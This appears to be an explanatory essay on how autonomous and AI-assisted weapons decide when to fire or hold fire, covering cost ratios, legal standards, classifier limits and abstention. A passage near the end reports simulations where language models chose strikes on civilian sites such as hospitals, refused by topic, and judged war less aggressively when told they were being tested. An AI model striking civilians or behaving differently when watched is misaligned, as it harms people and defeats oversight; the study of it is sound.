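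Presidents can add stricter rules. The current rules for strikes on terrorist groups are in the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for U.S. Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2021), from Donald Trump's first term. They require "near certainty" that the strike will not injure or kill noncombatants. The government blacked out the standard for whether the target is present, but press accounts at the time gave it as reasonable certainty, down from near certainty under Barack Obama. Trump reinstated these rules on 30 January 2025, replacing Joe Biden's, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). They allow exceptions and do not cover troops defending themselves. Because they concern counterterrorism, they would not ordinarily govern a war against another state's armed forces.

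The level of certainty required before firing in the war with Iran is not publicly known. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war's first days. After a missile destroyed an Iranian school, the New York Times, in a March 2026 report carried by TribLive, asked how certain the planners had to be and whether Hegseth had formally lowered that standard. The Pentagon declined to comment.

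According to the same report, commanders issue rules of engagement, although Hegseth has blamed military lawyers for strict ones. In practice, then, politicians and commanders set the ratio within loose legal limits, and the civilians who would bear W have no part in the decision.

A government can also cause more wrongful strikes by gathering less evidence, even if it keeps the same threshold. In early 2025 Hegseth asked commanders about cutting the staff who study civilian life around potential targets. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The command had 16 such staff, said it needed at least nine, and had one when the war with Iran began. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed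 restoring part of the programme, with 70 full-time staff in all.

### Should the required certainty vary?

Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of one fixed threshold. They argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and they express this as an inequality:

V(DE) × P(DE) > V(UH) × P(UH)

The left side is the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it. The right side is the value of the unintended harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target, times the probability of that harm. The first probability is the chance that the identification is right, the weapon works, and the death or damage produces the military result. The second is the chance that the identification is wrong and the weapon works.

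If the weapon is equally likely to work in both cases, that factor cancels. What remains is the firing threshold from the start of this section, with one addition. Writing n for the degree to which a successful strike would bring about the desired result, the condition becomes:

p > W/(W + nM)

With a cost ratio of 9 and n equal to 1, an attacker must be 90 per cent sure before firing. If killing an insurgent leader would achieve only half the intended disruption, because a deputy would take over, the required certainty rises to about 95 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss stress that this is a way of thinking and not a calculation to run in the field, since nobody can put exact values on the terms.

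Their inequality sets no minimum level of certainty, so if the target is valuable enough, it permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, argues instead that the evidence that a person is a lawful target must always clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's value falls, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

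Geoffrey Corn borrows graded standards from American search-and-seizure law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to fire on an obvious enemy tank in a conventional battle, while firing on an irregular fighter far from any battlefield would require something like clear and convincing proof. Corn's tiers would be the easiest of the three approaches to write into orders. The central disagreement, though, is between Haque's position and the inequality, over whether a large enough M can ever justify firing at odds worse than even.

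### When missing is the worse mistake

M is sometimes much larger than W. Suppose a radar shows an object that may be a ballistic missile heading for a barracks. If it is a missile and nobody fires, it will kill 40 people on average. If it is a friendly jet and the battery fires, two aircrew will die. If every death counts equally, W/M is 1/20 and the threshold for firing is just under 5 per cent. A crew that waited for 90 per cent certainty would hold fire even when there was a 50 per cent chance that the object was a missile. At that probability, the expected number of deaths is 20 if the crew holds fire and one if it fires.

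M should include only the deaths that firing would prevent. If the interceptor stops half the missiles it is fired at, M falls to 20 deaths and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. A low threshold still requires evidence. At the 2003 base rate of nine missiles to 41,000 friendly sorties, a cost ratio of 1/20 requires a likelihood ratio of about 230.

Troops under fire are in a similar position, and military rules allow for this. The British proviso is one example. Another is that US Africa Command, according to CBS News, can usually authorise a strike without approval from the executive branch when American or partner forces are in imminent danger. This is sensible when the danger is real, but it also gives commanders a reason to describe a strike as defensive.

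### Arkin's case for a machine that can wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could show more restraint than soldiers when a target's identity is uncertain, because a commander can sacrifice a robot rather than have it fire to protect itself.

Arkin is in effect lowering M, the cost of a miss, which raises the threshold for firing. Suppose two soldiers at a checkpoint see a figure approaching who may be an attacker or a lone civilian. If a miss would kill both soldiers and a wrongful shot would kill one civilian, the threshold is 33 per cent. If a robot replaces the soldiers and its loss counts as a ninety-ninth of a life, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, and the robot can wait until the stranger either attacks or walks past.

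That is an advantage, but it comes from removing the soldiers, not the human decision. An operator controlling the same robot by radio has no life at risk either, and can wait just as long. Autonomy adds something only where the radio link fails or the operator is too slow. The advantage also disappears when the machine is guarding people, because M then includes their lives. If a missile battery defending a barracks holds fire out of caution, the people inside may be killed.

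Armies also do not have to use robots this way. Arkin claims only that robots do not *need* to protect themselves, and an army that is short of expensive robots may decide to design them to do so.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) raises a different problem. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a robot would have to understand the person's intentions, which the organisation said it could not do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a later legal defence of autonomous weapons, replies that the law does not require this in the case of surrender. The person surrendering has to show it clearly, for instance by dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and a machine can learn to recognise that. This reply does not cover a frightened civilian running towards a checkpoint, who has no duty to signal anything. Arkin's robot could wait in that case, as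 long as there was nobody behind it to protect.

### Can a civilian death have a price?

Some people object to the whole calculation. On a common view in just war theory, a person's right not to be killed stays just as strong no matter how much killing him would benefit others. Putting W and M on the same scale assumes the opposite. Some delegates who negotiated Additional Protocol I had a related objection to its proportionality rule, which bars attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They complained that the rule compared things with no common measure.

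The objection is partly wrong, because anyone who fires under uncertainty acts as if some ratio were acceptable, whether or not they name it. Patriot's 9 correct engagements out of 11 give odds of 4.5 to 1, so firing on that record makes sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. If Israeli officers approved strikes from a list they believed to be 90 per cent right, as +972 Magazine's sources said, the implied ratio was at most 9, even before counting bystanders. Making W infinite would avoid the comparison, but it would also raise the threshold to 100 per cent and so rule out ever firing, which a pacifist can accept but an army can't.

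It remains true that a ratio people reveal by their conduct is not thereby justified. Someone who rejects adding up lives can still use the formula to find the implied ratio, then set a limit that no military benefit can override, as Haque does. Rejecting such addition is not enough to rule out autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend them while accepting that rights do not aggregate in this way.

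### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The threshold is applied to one shot at a time, so it doesn't account for the fact that every copy of a piece of software has the same faults. Suppose 1,000 weapons each fire once, and each shot has a 99 per cent chance of being right. On average, 10 shots will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong shots will nearly always be between 2 and 20. But if they come from a single hidden flaw that affects either every weapon or none, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 shots will be wrong, and otherwise none will be.

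The average is 10 in both cases, so the formula does not distinguish between them. Most people would consider a thousand wrongful strikes in an hour worse, because they could start or widen a war before anyone had time to find the fault. If errors that occur together are each twice as harmful, a cost ratio of 99 becomes 198 and the threshold rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, so shots at 99 per cent would no longer qualify.

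Releasing the weapons in batches helps more than adjusting the threshold. If the army fires 20 and checks the results before firing again, the flaw causes 20 wrongful engagements instead of 1,000, and the average number falls from 10 to 0.2. This works only if the check finds the flaw, and it gives up the speed that made a large fleet attractive.

Human forces share flaws too. A hundred careful officers working from the same outdated database will make the same mistake about the same building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems can amplify existing failures of this kind without creating them. But officers notice different things, and one may question an entry that the others accept, whereas identical copies of a program given the same data will not differ in this way.

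### The same vehicle, twice

Suppose software correctly estimates a 95 per cent chance that a pickup truck is carrying a bomb. If there is no bomb, the truck holds four civilians.

In the first case the truck is parked outside a farmhouse and a drone is watching it. If the force holds fire, it will probably get another chance, so waiting loses only a tenth of a life on average. The cost ratio is 4 to 0.1, or 40, and the threshold is 97.6 per cent, so the force should hold fire. Merriam's reading of the law also supports holding fire, since the headquarters has time to find out more. With a one-in-twenty chance of killing a civilian family, it would also be hard to claim near certainty.

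In the second case the truck is racing towards a convoy, and a bomb would kill eight soldiers. The ratio is now 4 to 8, and the threshold is 33 per cent. Firing leads to 0.2 expected deaths and holding fire to 7.6. Firing satisfies Schmitt and Schauss's inequality. It also passes Haque's stricter test, because the evidence clearly favours a bomb and more people would die from wrongly holding fire than from wrongly firing.

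The inequality and Haque's rule give different answers if the probability is 40 per cent. The inequality still favours firing, because holding fire leads to 3.2 expected deaths and firing to 2.4. Haque would hold fire, because the truck is more likely to be innocent than not. The treaty does not clearly settle which is right.

Even a 40 per cent probability is harder to reach than it sounds. If one in 1,000 vehicles that come near a convoy carries a bomb, and speeding is 50 times as common among bombers as among other drivers, a speeding truck has less than a 5 per cent chance of carrying one. The danger to the convoy lowers the probability that the soldiers need before firing, but it doesn't make the truck any more likely to carry a bomb.

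Arkin's argument also applies to the convoy. If the trucks had no crews, and losing them counted for less than about a fifth of a human life, even being 95 per cent sure would not be enough to fire.

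## Why deciding to hold fire is harder than deciding to engage

A firing threshold protects a family in a pickup truck only if the software gives that truck a low probability of carrying a bomb. Software can be very good at finding trucks with bombs and still give too high a probability to trucks without them. More generally, a system can find targets well but be poor at recognising when it must not strike.

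Restraint means recognising that something is off limits and leaving it alone for that reason. Software that never flags anything will never flag a civilian, but it does so without recognising anything as off limits, so it isn't showing restraint. A fair test would present a launcher and a fuel tanker of the same size, in the same conditions, and check whether the system engages the launcher and spares the tanker.

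A single threshold determines whether to engage or hold fire, so neither decision can be logically harder than the other. If holding fire is harder, the cause must lie in the evidence, the training, the feedback or the consequences. The argument that it is harder has five premises, some much stronger than others.

### Non-targets are an open-ended set

The software can engage once an object matches a target type on its list, but to hold fire correctly it must distinguish those targets from everything else that could produce the same match. No one can write a complete list of these other objects, which include fuel tankers, combine harvesters, burnt-out wrecks, inflatable decoys and buses with scaffolding on their roofs.

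Many classifiers cannot reject an object. As the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, a traditional classifier has to assign every object to one of the classes it learned in training. If it learned ten types of military vehicle and then receives an image of a bus, it returns whichever of the ten the bus most resembles. Methods that let a classifier label an object "none of these" are called open-set recognition. Open-set recognition is difficult because unknown objects are so varied that no sample of them represents the rest.

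Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, describe a radar method for rejecting "confusers", or objects that are not targets, developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Networks without special training are overconfident about unfamiliar objects, so their outputs for targets and confusers look alike. This method trains the network to respond strongly to targets and weakly to a few sample confusers, and the software then rejects anything whose response falls below a cut-off. The researchers keep some confusers out of training and use them only in the test, because they cannot know what will turn up in the field. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that a cut-off that works at first may become less accurate as more new kinds of object appear.

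Adding objects to the list a recognition system knows may make it worse at handling the rest. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested it on images taken from a steeper or shallower angle than some of the training images. When none of the types had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network named 22.4 per cent of the vehicles correctly. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, it named 9 per cent of those few correctly and mostly mistook them for the better-covered types. These were known vehicles at an unfamiliar angle, but a system with a longer list of targets could plausibly mistake unknown vehicles for listed ones in the same way.

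A precise enough match can exclude everything else without a list of non-targets when the target has a distinctive signature that its crew cannot hide. But if the crew uses a tarpaulin to disguise a launcher as a lorry, software that still has to find the launcher must accept a looser match, which real lorries will also satisfy.

### Training data hold few look-alikes

For more than 25 years, the main test of radar target recognition has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten vehicles. Eight are tanks, armoured carriers, artillery or air-defence vehicles, one is a military truck and one is a bulldozer (*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, 2023). The set has no bus, ambulance or tractor, so a high score on MSTAR is no evidence that a network would not mistake one for a target.

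The score is not good evidence that the network recognises the vehicle. Shaya trained networks on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images showing only the vehicle. The newer test set, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 civilian vehicle types.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the vehicle visible | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 98.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
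| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 per cent | 63.3 per cent | 87.3 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 per cent | 6.9 per cent | 30.8 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

Even with no vehicle in the picture, the network chose the correct one of ten vehicles nearly three-quarters of the time, because each vehicle's surroundings differed slightly from the others'. In new scenes the surroundings misled it, and it was more accurate when they were removed. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images relied on the background even more. If a network has learned to recognise tanks partly by the ground they stood on, it may label a farm lorry parked on similar ground as a tank.

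The shortage of data can be fixed, though. ATRNet-STAR holds nearly 100,000 images of civilian vehicles, and simulators can produce radar images from three-dimensional models, although Flynn and colleagues warn that these do not quite match real ones. If the civilian set were simply merged with MSTAR, a network could tell tanks from cars by the field each stood in, so the fix requires images of civilian and military vehicles taken in the same places by the same radar. Collecting them is expensive but possible, so this premise describes current practice rather than a permanent limit.

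### Correct restraint leaves no record

If the software holds fire on a lorry and the lorry drives away, nobody files a report or finds out whether it was a launcher.

| What happened | What the record usually shows |
|---|---|
| Correct strike | A destroyed target |
| Wrongful strike | An error if someone investigates, otherwise often a success |
| Missed target | Nothing, unless it attacks later |
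| Correct decision to hold fire | Nothing |

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts that their main example was bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would offend before trial only if it releases him. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. If a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, it cannot tell how many ill patients the first examination missed.

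If investigators examined every strike properly, the record would contain all the wrongful strikes and none of the missed targets. Retraining would then correct only the wrongful strikes, which on its own should make a weapon too cautious. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this problem in software that filters its own options. If the software wrongly gives an option a low score, it never tries that option, so nothing corrects the score.

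The bias favours firing because armed forces have initially recorded some wrongful strikes as successes, and because missed targets sometimes reveal themselves by attacking. Suppose a force strikes 100 vehicles, of which 60 are launchers. If investigators discover only 10 of the 40 mistakes, the force logs the other 90 strikes as successes. Software retrained on that log learns from 30 civilian vehicles labelled as launchers, and from no civilian vehicles that it rightly spared. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example with this structure. Every case the model accepts turns out well, and the training data leave out the cases it rejects, so training pushes the model's setting to the highest value allowed.

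If engineers train the software on labelled images and then freeze it, this premise applies only to the people who judge from the log how well the software is working. The standard remedy is to give every case at least a small chance of selection, so that some outcomes become known for all kinds of case. An army may not fire at random vehicles to gather data, but it can have a drone follow a random sample of the vehicles it left alone. This takes flying hours away from the search for new targets.

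### A strike cannot be undone

A drone that overlooks a launcher at noon may find it at one o'clock, but if it hits a bus, it can't undo the mistake. It can therefore get several chances to find a target, but it must hold fire every time it sees something it shouldn't hit.

Suppose software flags a launcher 60 per cent of the time on each pass and a certain kind of civilian lorry 5 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Over three passes, it flags 94 per cent of the launchers at least once. If the drone fires on the first flag, it also hits 14 per cent of the lorries, and each further pass increases both percentages.

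But that result comes from the firing rule. If the drone fires only after three flags out of three, it hits one lorry in 8,000 but engages only 22 per cent of the launchers. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a missile battery is defending a barracks. Irreversibility makes a wrongful strike worse and is a good reason to hold fire when in doubt. But it does not make a lorry harder to recognise, so this is the weakest of the five premises as an argument about difficulty.

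### Status is not visible in shape or heat

Additional Protocol I protects enemy fighters who are out of the fight, including prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded to defend themselves. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in a second with no change in his uniform or body heat. A tank looks the same after its crew has abandoned it. A civilian who phones in directions for a mortar loses protection while doing so, but he looks like anyone else on the phone.

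A surrendering soldier has to signal it, and a machine can learn the signals. A wounded soldier may give no such signal, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the duty to spare the wounded depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. The law does not require a pilot strafing a trench to notice a wounded man whom an infantryman at its edge would see. The article concedes that lookouts, supply carriers and people planting bombs are hard for a machine to recognise, and suggests treating them all as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise.

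This works as a legal defence of the attacker, but it doesn't make the wounded man in the trench any easier to see. The article also requires attackers who cannot recognise incapacity to limit their weapons to enemies who are clearly still able to fight. This stricter condition is hard to reconcile with the pilot example and, if applied, would keep many simple autonomous weapons away from trenches. People also misread intent, both in shoot-or-hold experiments and in war, but a person at a checkpoint can shout a question and listen to the answer, while a heat sensor can only detect heat.

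### Why holding fire might be the easy part

The best reply to this argument is that holding fire is the default. A weapon that fires only on a match can spare a hospital without being able to recognize one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that where fighters wear no uniform, the law often requires holding fire until someone uses a weapon. Object recognition can help determine whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing.

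The default of holding fire protects nearly everything that does not resemble a target, but it does not protect a fuel tanker that the system has already matched to one. Such look-alikes are the cases that require restraint, so the value of the default depends on how many of them there are.

Some settings contain hardly any civilian look-alikes. The same article points out that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, and that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners. It adds that anti-missile systems engage objects that can only be hostile. That is true of missiles, but in 2003 Patriot also engaged two friendly jets that it had classified as missiles, so a setting without civilian look-alikes can still contain friendly ones. On land, the article acknowledges that an anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles.

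Critics also need to answer the article's comparison between a bomb and a small armed drone. In its example, a headquarters has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a bomb would kill them all. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well, so it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephones for pistols, and would kill three to five of the civilians. The article argues that if the attack would be lawful with the bomb, the attacker must use the drone. The numbers are invented, but the logic is sound because a bomb can't spare any of the civilians. The example shows that a machine that is poor at holding fire can be better than a bomb, but not whether it would be better than soldiers or than waiting until the civilians have left.

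### Detectors of protected objects

Another reply is to treat restraint as a recognition task. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. Humans choose the target in the usual way. As the weapon approaches, its seeker looks for a short list of things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a known protected site or a signal of surrender. If one appears unexpectedly, the weapon aborts. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's "ethical governor", software that would reason about everything the laws of war permit. MinAI needs much less interpretation and can only prevent a strike.

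Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), of the research organisation CNA, propose something similar in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drawing on an analysis of several thousand incidents. Their software would alert people instead of aborting. It would look for protected symbols and for civilians who wander into the target area, compare the scene with the older pictures that planners used to estimate civilian harm, and warn when the drone is no longer following the vehicle it started with. The last two checks are clever because they detect changes in a known scene, which doesn't require a list of everything civilian.

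An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal and that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Someone could also disguise a real emblem so that software misreads it. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier read every one as a speed-limit sign, but another team found no errors when the software had to locate the sign for itself, as a weapon would.

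A more basic problem is that protected objects are rare. As an invented example, suppose that planners approve 1,000 strikes and have overlooked civilians or a protected site in 10 of them. On a sensitive setting, a detector catches 90 per cent of the overlooked cases and wrongly aborts 5 per cent of the lawful strikes. On a strict setting, it catches 60 per cent and wrongly aborts 1 per cent.

| | Wrongful strikes that go ahead | Lawful strikes aborted | Share of aborts that are correct |
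|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 0 | – |
| Sensitive setting | 1 | about 50 | 15 per cent |
| Strict setting | 4 | about 10 | 38 per cent |

This is the base-rate problem with the roles reversed. If a target detector misses a launcher, the force may find it again, but if a detector of protected objects misses, the people it should have protected die. A detector of protected objects therefore needs a sensitive setting, and most of its aborts will be false. With these numbers, that setting is worthwhile only to a commander who considers a wrongful strike more than 13 times as bad as losing a lawful one, and other commanders will want to lower the sensitivity.

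Confirming that a detector of protected objects works is hard for the same reason. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of them, testers need about 300 realistic trials in a row without a miss. Most civilian vehicles also display no emblem. If one in 200 does, the absence of an emblem raises the odds that a vehicle is a target by only half a per cent.

Even so, catching nine mistakes out of ten is a large gain if planners stay as careful as before. If they start relying on the detector and overlook civilians in 100 strikes instead of 10, the sensitive setting lets 10 wrongful strikes through, as many as before they had the detector. Lewis and Ilachinski reported that the Australian military had already run field experiments on recognising protected symbols, but they did not see armed forces anywhere seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

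### Tests of language models that choose targets

Some commanders now use language models to help list and rank targets, and researchers have begun to test language models in simulated wars. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets (an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city).

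| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

Even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in under 2 per cent of its actions. But six countries with three actions a turn can take about 250 actions in a simulation, so it still hit at least one civilian target in most runs. The average expected death toll of a civilian or dual-use strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall cautions that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes, and there were no human players for comparison.

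The menu labeled the hospital as a hospital, so misidentification cannot explain why the models sometimes selected it for a strike.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine other models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the laws of war at 92 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 31 to 39 per cent, and compressing one of them to run faster cut its score from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limit more often also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice the limit, but a correlation across nine models suggests this without proving it. The scores also came from a panel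 of three of the tested models, though the panel followed checklists written by military lawyers.

The benchmark shows that restraint differs from inaction. GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18 per cent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, yet had a lower compliance score. The commercial models' refusals depended on the topic rather than the legal problem. These models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable.

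The benchmark is evidence against the main claim, however, because restraint rose with skill. The models with the best tactical scores, which included target selection, also had the best legal scores, and the small models were worst at both. Absolute scores from such tests also need caution, because models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said this was a test of alignment with human values lowered the average from 21 to 7. The question was about starting wars, not choosing targets, but the same effect could raise a model's score in a targeting test.

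Drinkall's simulations and *WARBENCH* concern decision-support software that proposes targets in words, so they provide no evidence on whether an image classifier can tell a hospital from a barracks. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence because its models had to judge pictures. Three small commercial models each directed four robots defending an area in a simulation. Each approaching object had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian drone that looked much like the hostile one.

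In 240 games, the models sent a robot after a bird at most once. Each model sent robots after civilian drones dozens of times or more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. Only about 30 civilian drones would have appeared in those 80 games, so many of the 134 orders must have been repeats against the same drone. Birds and civilian drones were equally common, so the difference is probably because civilian drones look more like the target. The models received a clean still picture of each object regardless of its distance, and a real sensor would have made civilian drones harder to tell from targets.

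## Abstention: classifiers that may decline to answer

A system with a single threshold holds fire both on a vehicle it has clearly recognised as a bus and on one heavily obscured by dust. An abstaining classifier separates the two cases by giving no label when the evidence is too weak.

Such a system has three ways of not firing. "Not a target" is a conclusion about the vehicle, and the force can stop watching it. "I do not know" means the evidence is insufficient, so the vehicle should stay on the list until someone learns more. "Ask a human", or deferral, passes the decision to a person, which requires someone with time to answer and a working radio link. Designers can easily merge the three because none leads directly to a shot.

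*Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007) presents a spreadsheet, built for the US Air Force, that compared five recognition algorithms on 3,893 test runs. Three of the algorithms could return "Unknown", which Kerns treated as equivalent to "Clutter", the label for things like trees and animals. "Unknown" was therefore scored as correct for a look-alike and as an error for a real tank. Merging the two labels makes no difference to a decision to fire, since both mean holding fire. But "Clutter" does not appear on the operator's display. If "Unknown" doesn't either, a pilot flying towards an air-defence launcher gets no warning that the software found something it could not identify.

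Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that software should convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person who decides. A score of 50 per cent for "launcher" might come from a sharp picture that fits a launcher and a fuel tanker equally well, or from a picture that shows almost nothing. The transferable belief model can distinguish these cases because it lets software assign belief to "launcher or tanker" as a group without dividing it between them.

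### When abstaining is worth its price

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The rule extends the firing threshold by adding A, the cost of abstaining. As before, p is the probability that the object is a target, W is the cost of a wrongful engagement and M is the cost of a missed target.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Fire | (1 − p)W |
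| Dismiss as not a target | pM |
| Abstain | A |

Let p be the probability that the object is a target, and let W, M and A be the losses from firing on a non-target, dismissing a target and abstaining, respectively. Firing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p)W < A, which means p > 1 − A/W. Dismissing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when pM < A, which means p < A/M. The system should abstain when A/M < p < 1 − A/W.

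Suppose that W is 99, M is 1 and A is 0.1, so that abstaining costs a tenth as much as missing a target. The system should fire when the probability that an object is a target is above about 99.9 per cent, dismiss the object when it is below 10 per cent, and abstain in between. Without the option to abstain, it would fire above 99 per cent and dismiss everything else. The option therefore raises the threshold for firing and stops the system from dismissing objects that are probably targets.

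There is room to abstain only if the lower limit is below the upper one, so A/M must be less than 1 − A/W. This rearranges to:

A < WM/(W + M)

The right-hand side is the expected cost at the old firing threshold, where firing and holding fire are equally bad. A system that always chooses the better of the two never faces a higher expected cost, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than this. With equal error costs of 1, abstaining must cost less than half as much as an error. With W at 99 and M at 1, it must cost less than 0.99. If it costs 0.9, the system would abstain only when the probability that the object is a target is between 90 and about 99.1 per cent.

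The depot from the base-rate section, where 5 of the 100 vehicles are launchers, illustrates the rule. The launcher software has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. In the table, the software's errors are assumed to be independent from look to look.

| Flags in a row | Chance of a launcher | If the system must choose | If abstaining costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 per cent | Hold fire | Look again |
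| 2 | 99.2 per cent | Fire | Look again |
| 3 | 99.98 per cent | Fire | Fire |

After two flags, firing has an expected cost of 0.83, more than eight times the cost of another look. On the open road, where only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, a single flag gives a probability of 4.5 per cent. This is below the 10 per cent threshold, so the rule dismisses the vehicle. At this base rate, a vehicle flagged once gets another look only if the look costs less than 0.045.

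A is hard to set because it has to include everything that happens after the system abstains: fuel, an analyst's time, the chance that the launcher drives away, and the mistakes of whoever decides next. If the system abstains and nobody looks again, the cost is pM, the same as for dismissing the vehicle, plus the cost of the abstention itself. Abstaining is therefore useful only if it leads to new evidence or a better judge.

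### Coverage, selective risk and three ways to set the rule

Two numbers describe how a classifier performs when it may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, answers 800 and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 1 per cent. A stricter cut-off for answering usually lowers both. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve, which serves the same purpose as the ROC curve for a classifier that always answers.

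A commander can choose a point on the curve in three ways. The first, used by Chow, is to assign a cost to abstention and minimise the total cost. The second is to cap the selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit, which suits someone who can state a tolerable error rate but not how many analyst hours it is worth spending to avoid one missed launcher. The third is to set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. For example, if the software examines 2,000 vehicles a day and the analysts can check only 200, the software has to answer at least 90 per cent of cases by itself.

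*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule. For each object, the system finds the label with the lowest expected cost. It gives that label if the cost is below a cut-off and abstains if the cost is above it. If the cost equals the cut-off, the system may have to choose between the two at random. The three rules differ only in whether the price, the cap or the floor determines the cut-off. The proof allows any number of labels and any set of error costs, so it applies directly to W and M.

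### Ambiguous objects and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. The object may be ambiguous, meaning that it lies where the known classes overlap, as when a tarpaulin makes a launcher look like a lorry. More training data may not help, because the picture may lack the information needed to tell the two apart. The object may instead be unfamiliar, meaning that it differs too much from anything in the training data. It may be a new type of vehicle or disguised to fool the software, or its picture may come from a broken sensor.

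A picture from another angle may be enough to identify an ambiguous object. An unfamiliar object usually stays unfamiliar from every angle, so the system needs a person who recognises it, or new training data.

Methods also differ in where the decision to abstain takes place. A separate filter can examine each image before the classifier does and remove those unlike the training data. Engineers can add such a filter to any existing classifier, but it can't detect ambiguity because it doesn't use the classifier's scores. A second design uses those scores, so it can catch ambiguous objects. A third trains the classifier and the abstention rule as one model.

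### A cut-off on confidence, or a network trained to abstain

The simplest method is for a neural network to abstain when its confidence is below a chosen cut-off. The network's last layer usually converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and engineers treat the largest as the network's confidence. The method fails when a wrong answer has high confidence, which is common on new kinds of data.

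In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network to decide when to abstain. They compare it to a student who knows that her exam will have ten questions, each on a different topic, and that she need answer only five. She does better by studying five topics well than by studying all ten.

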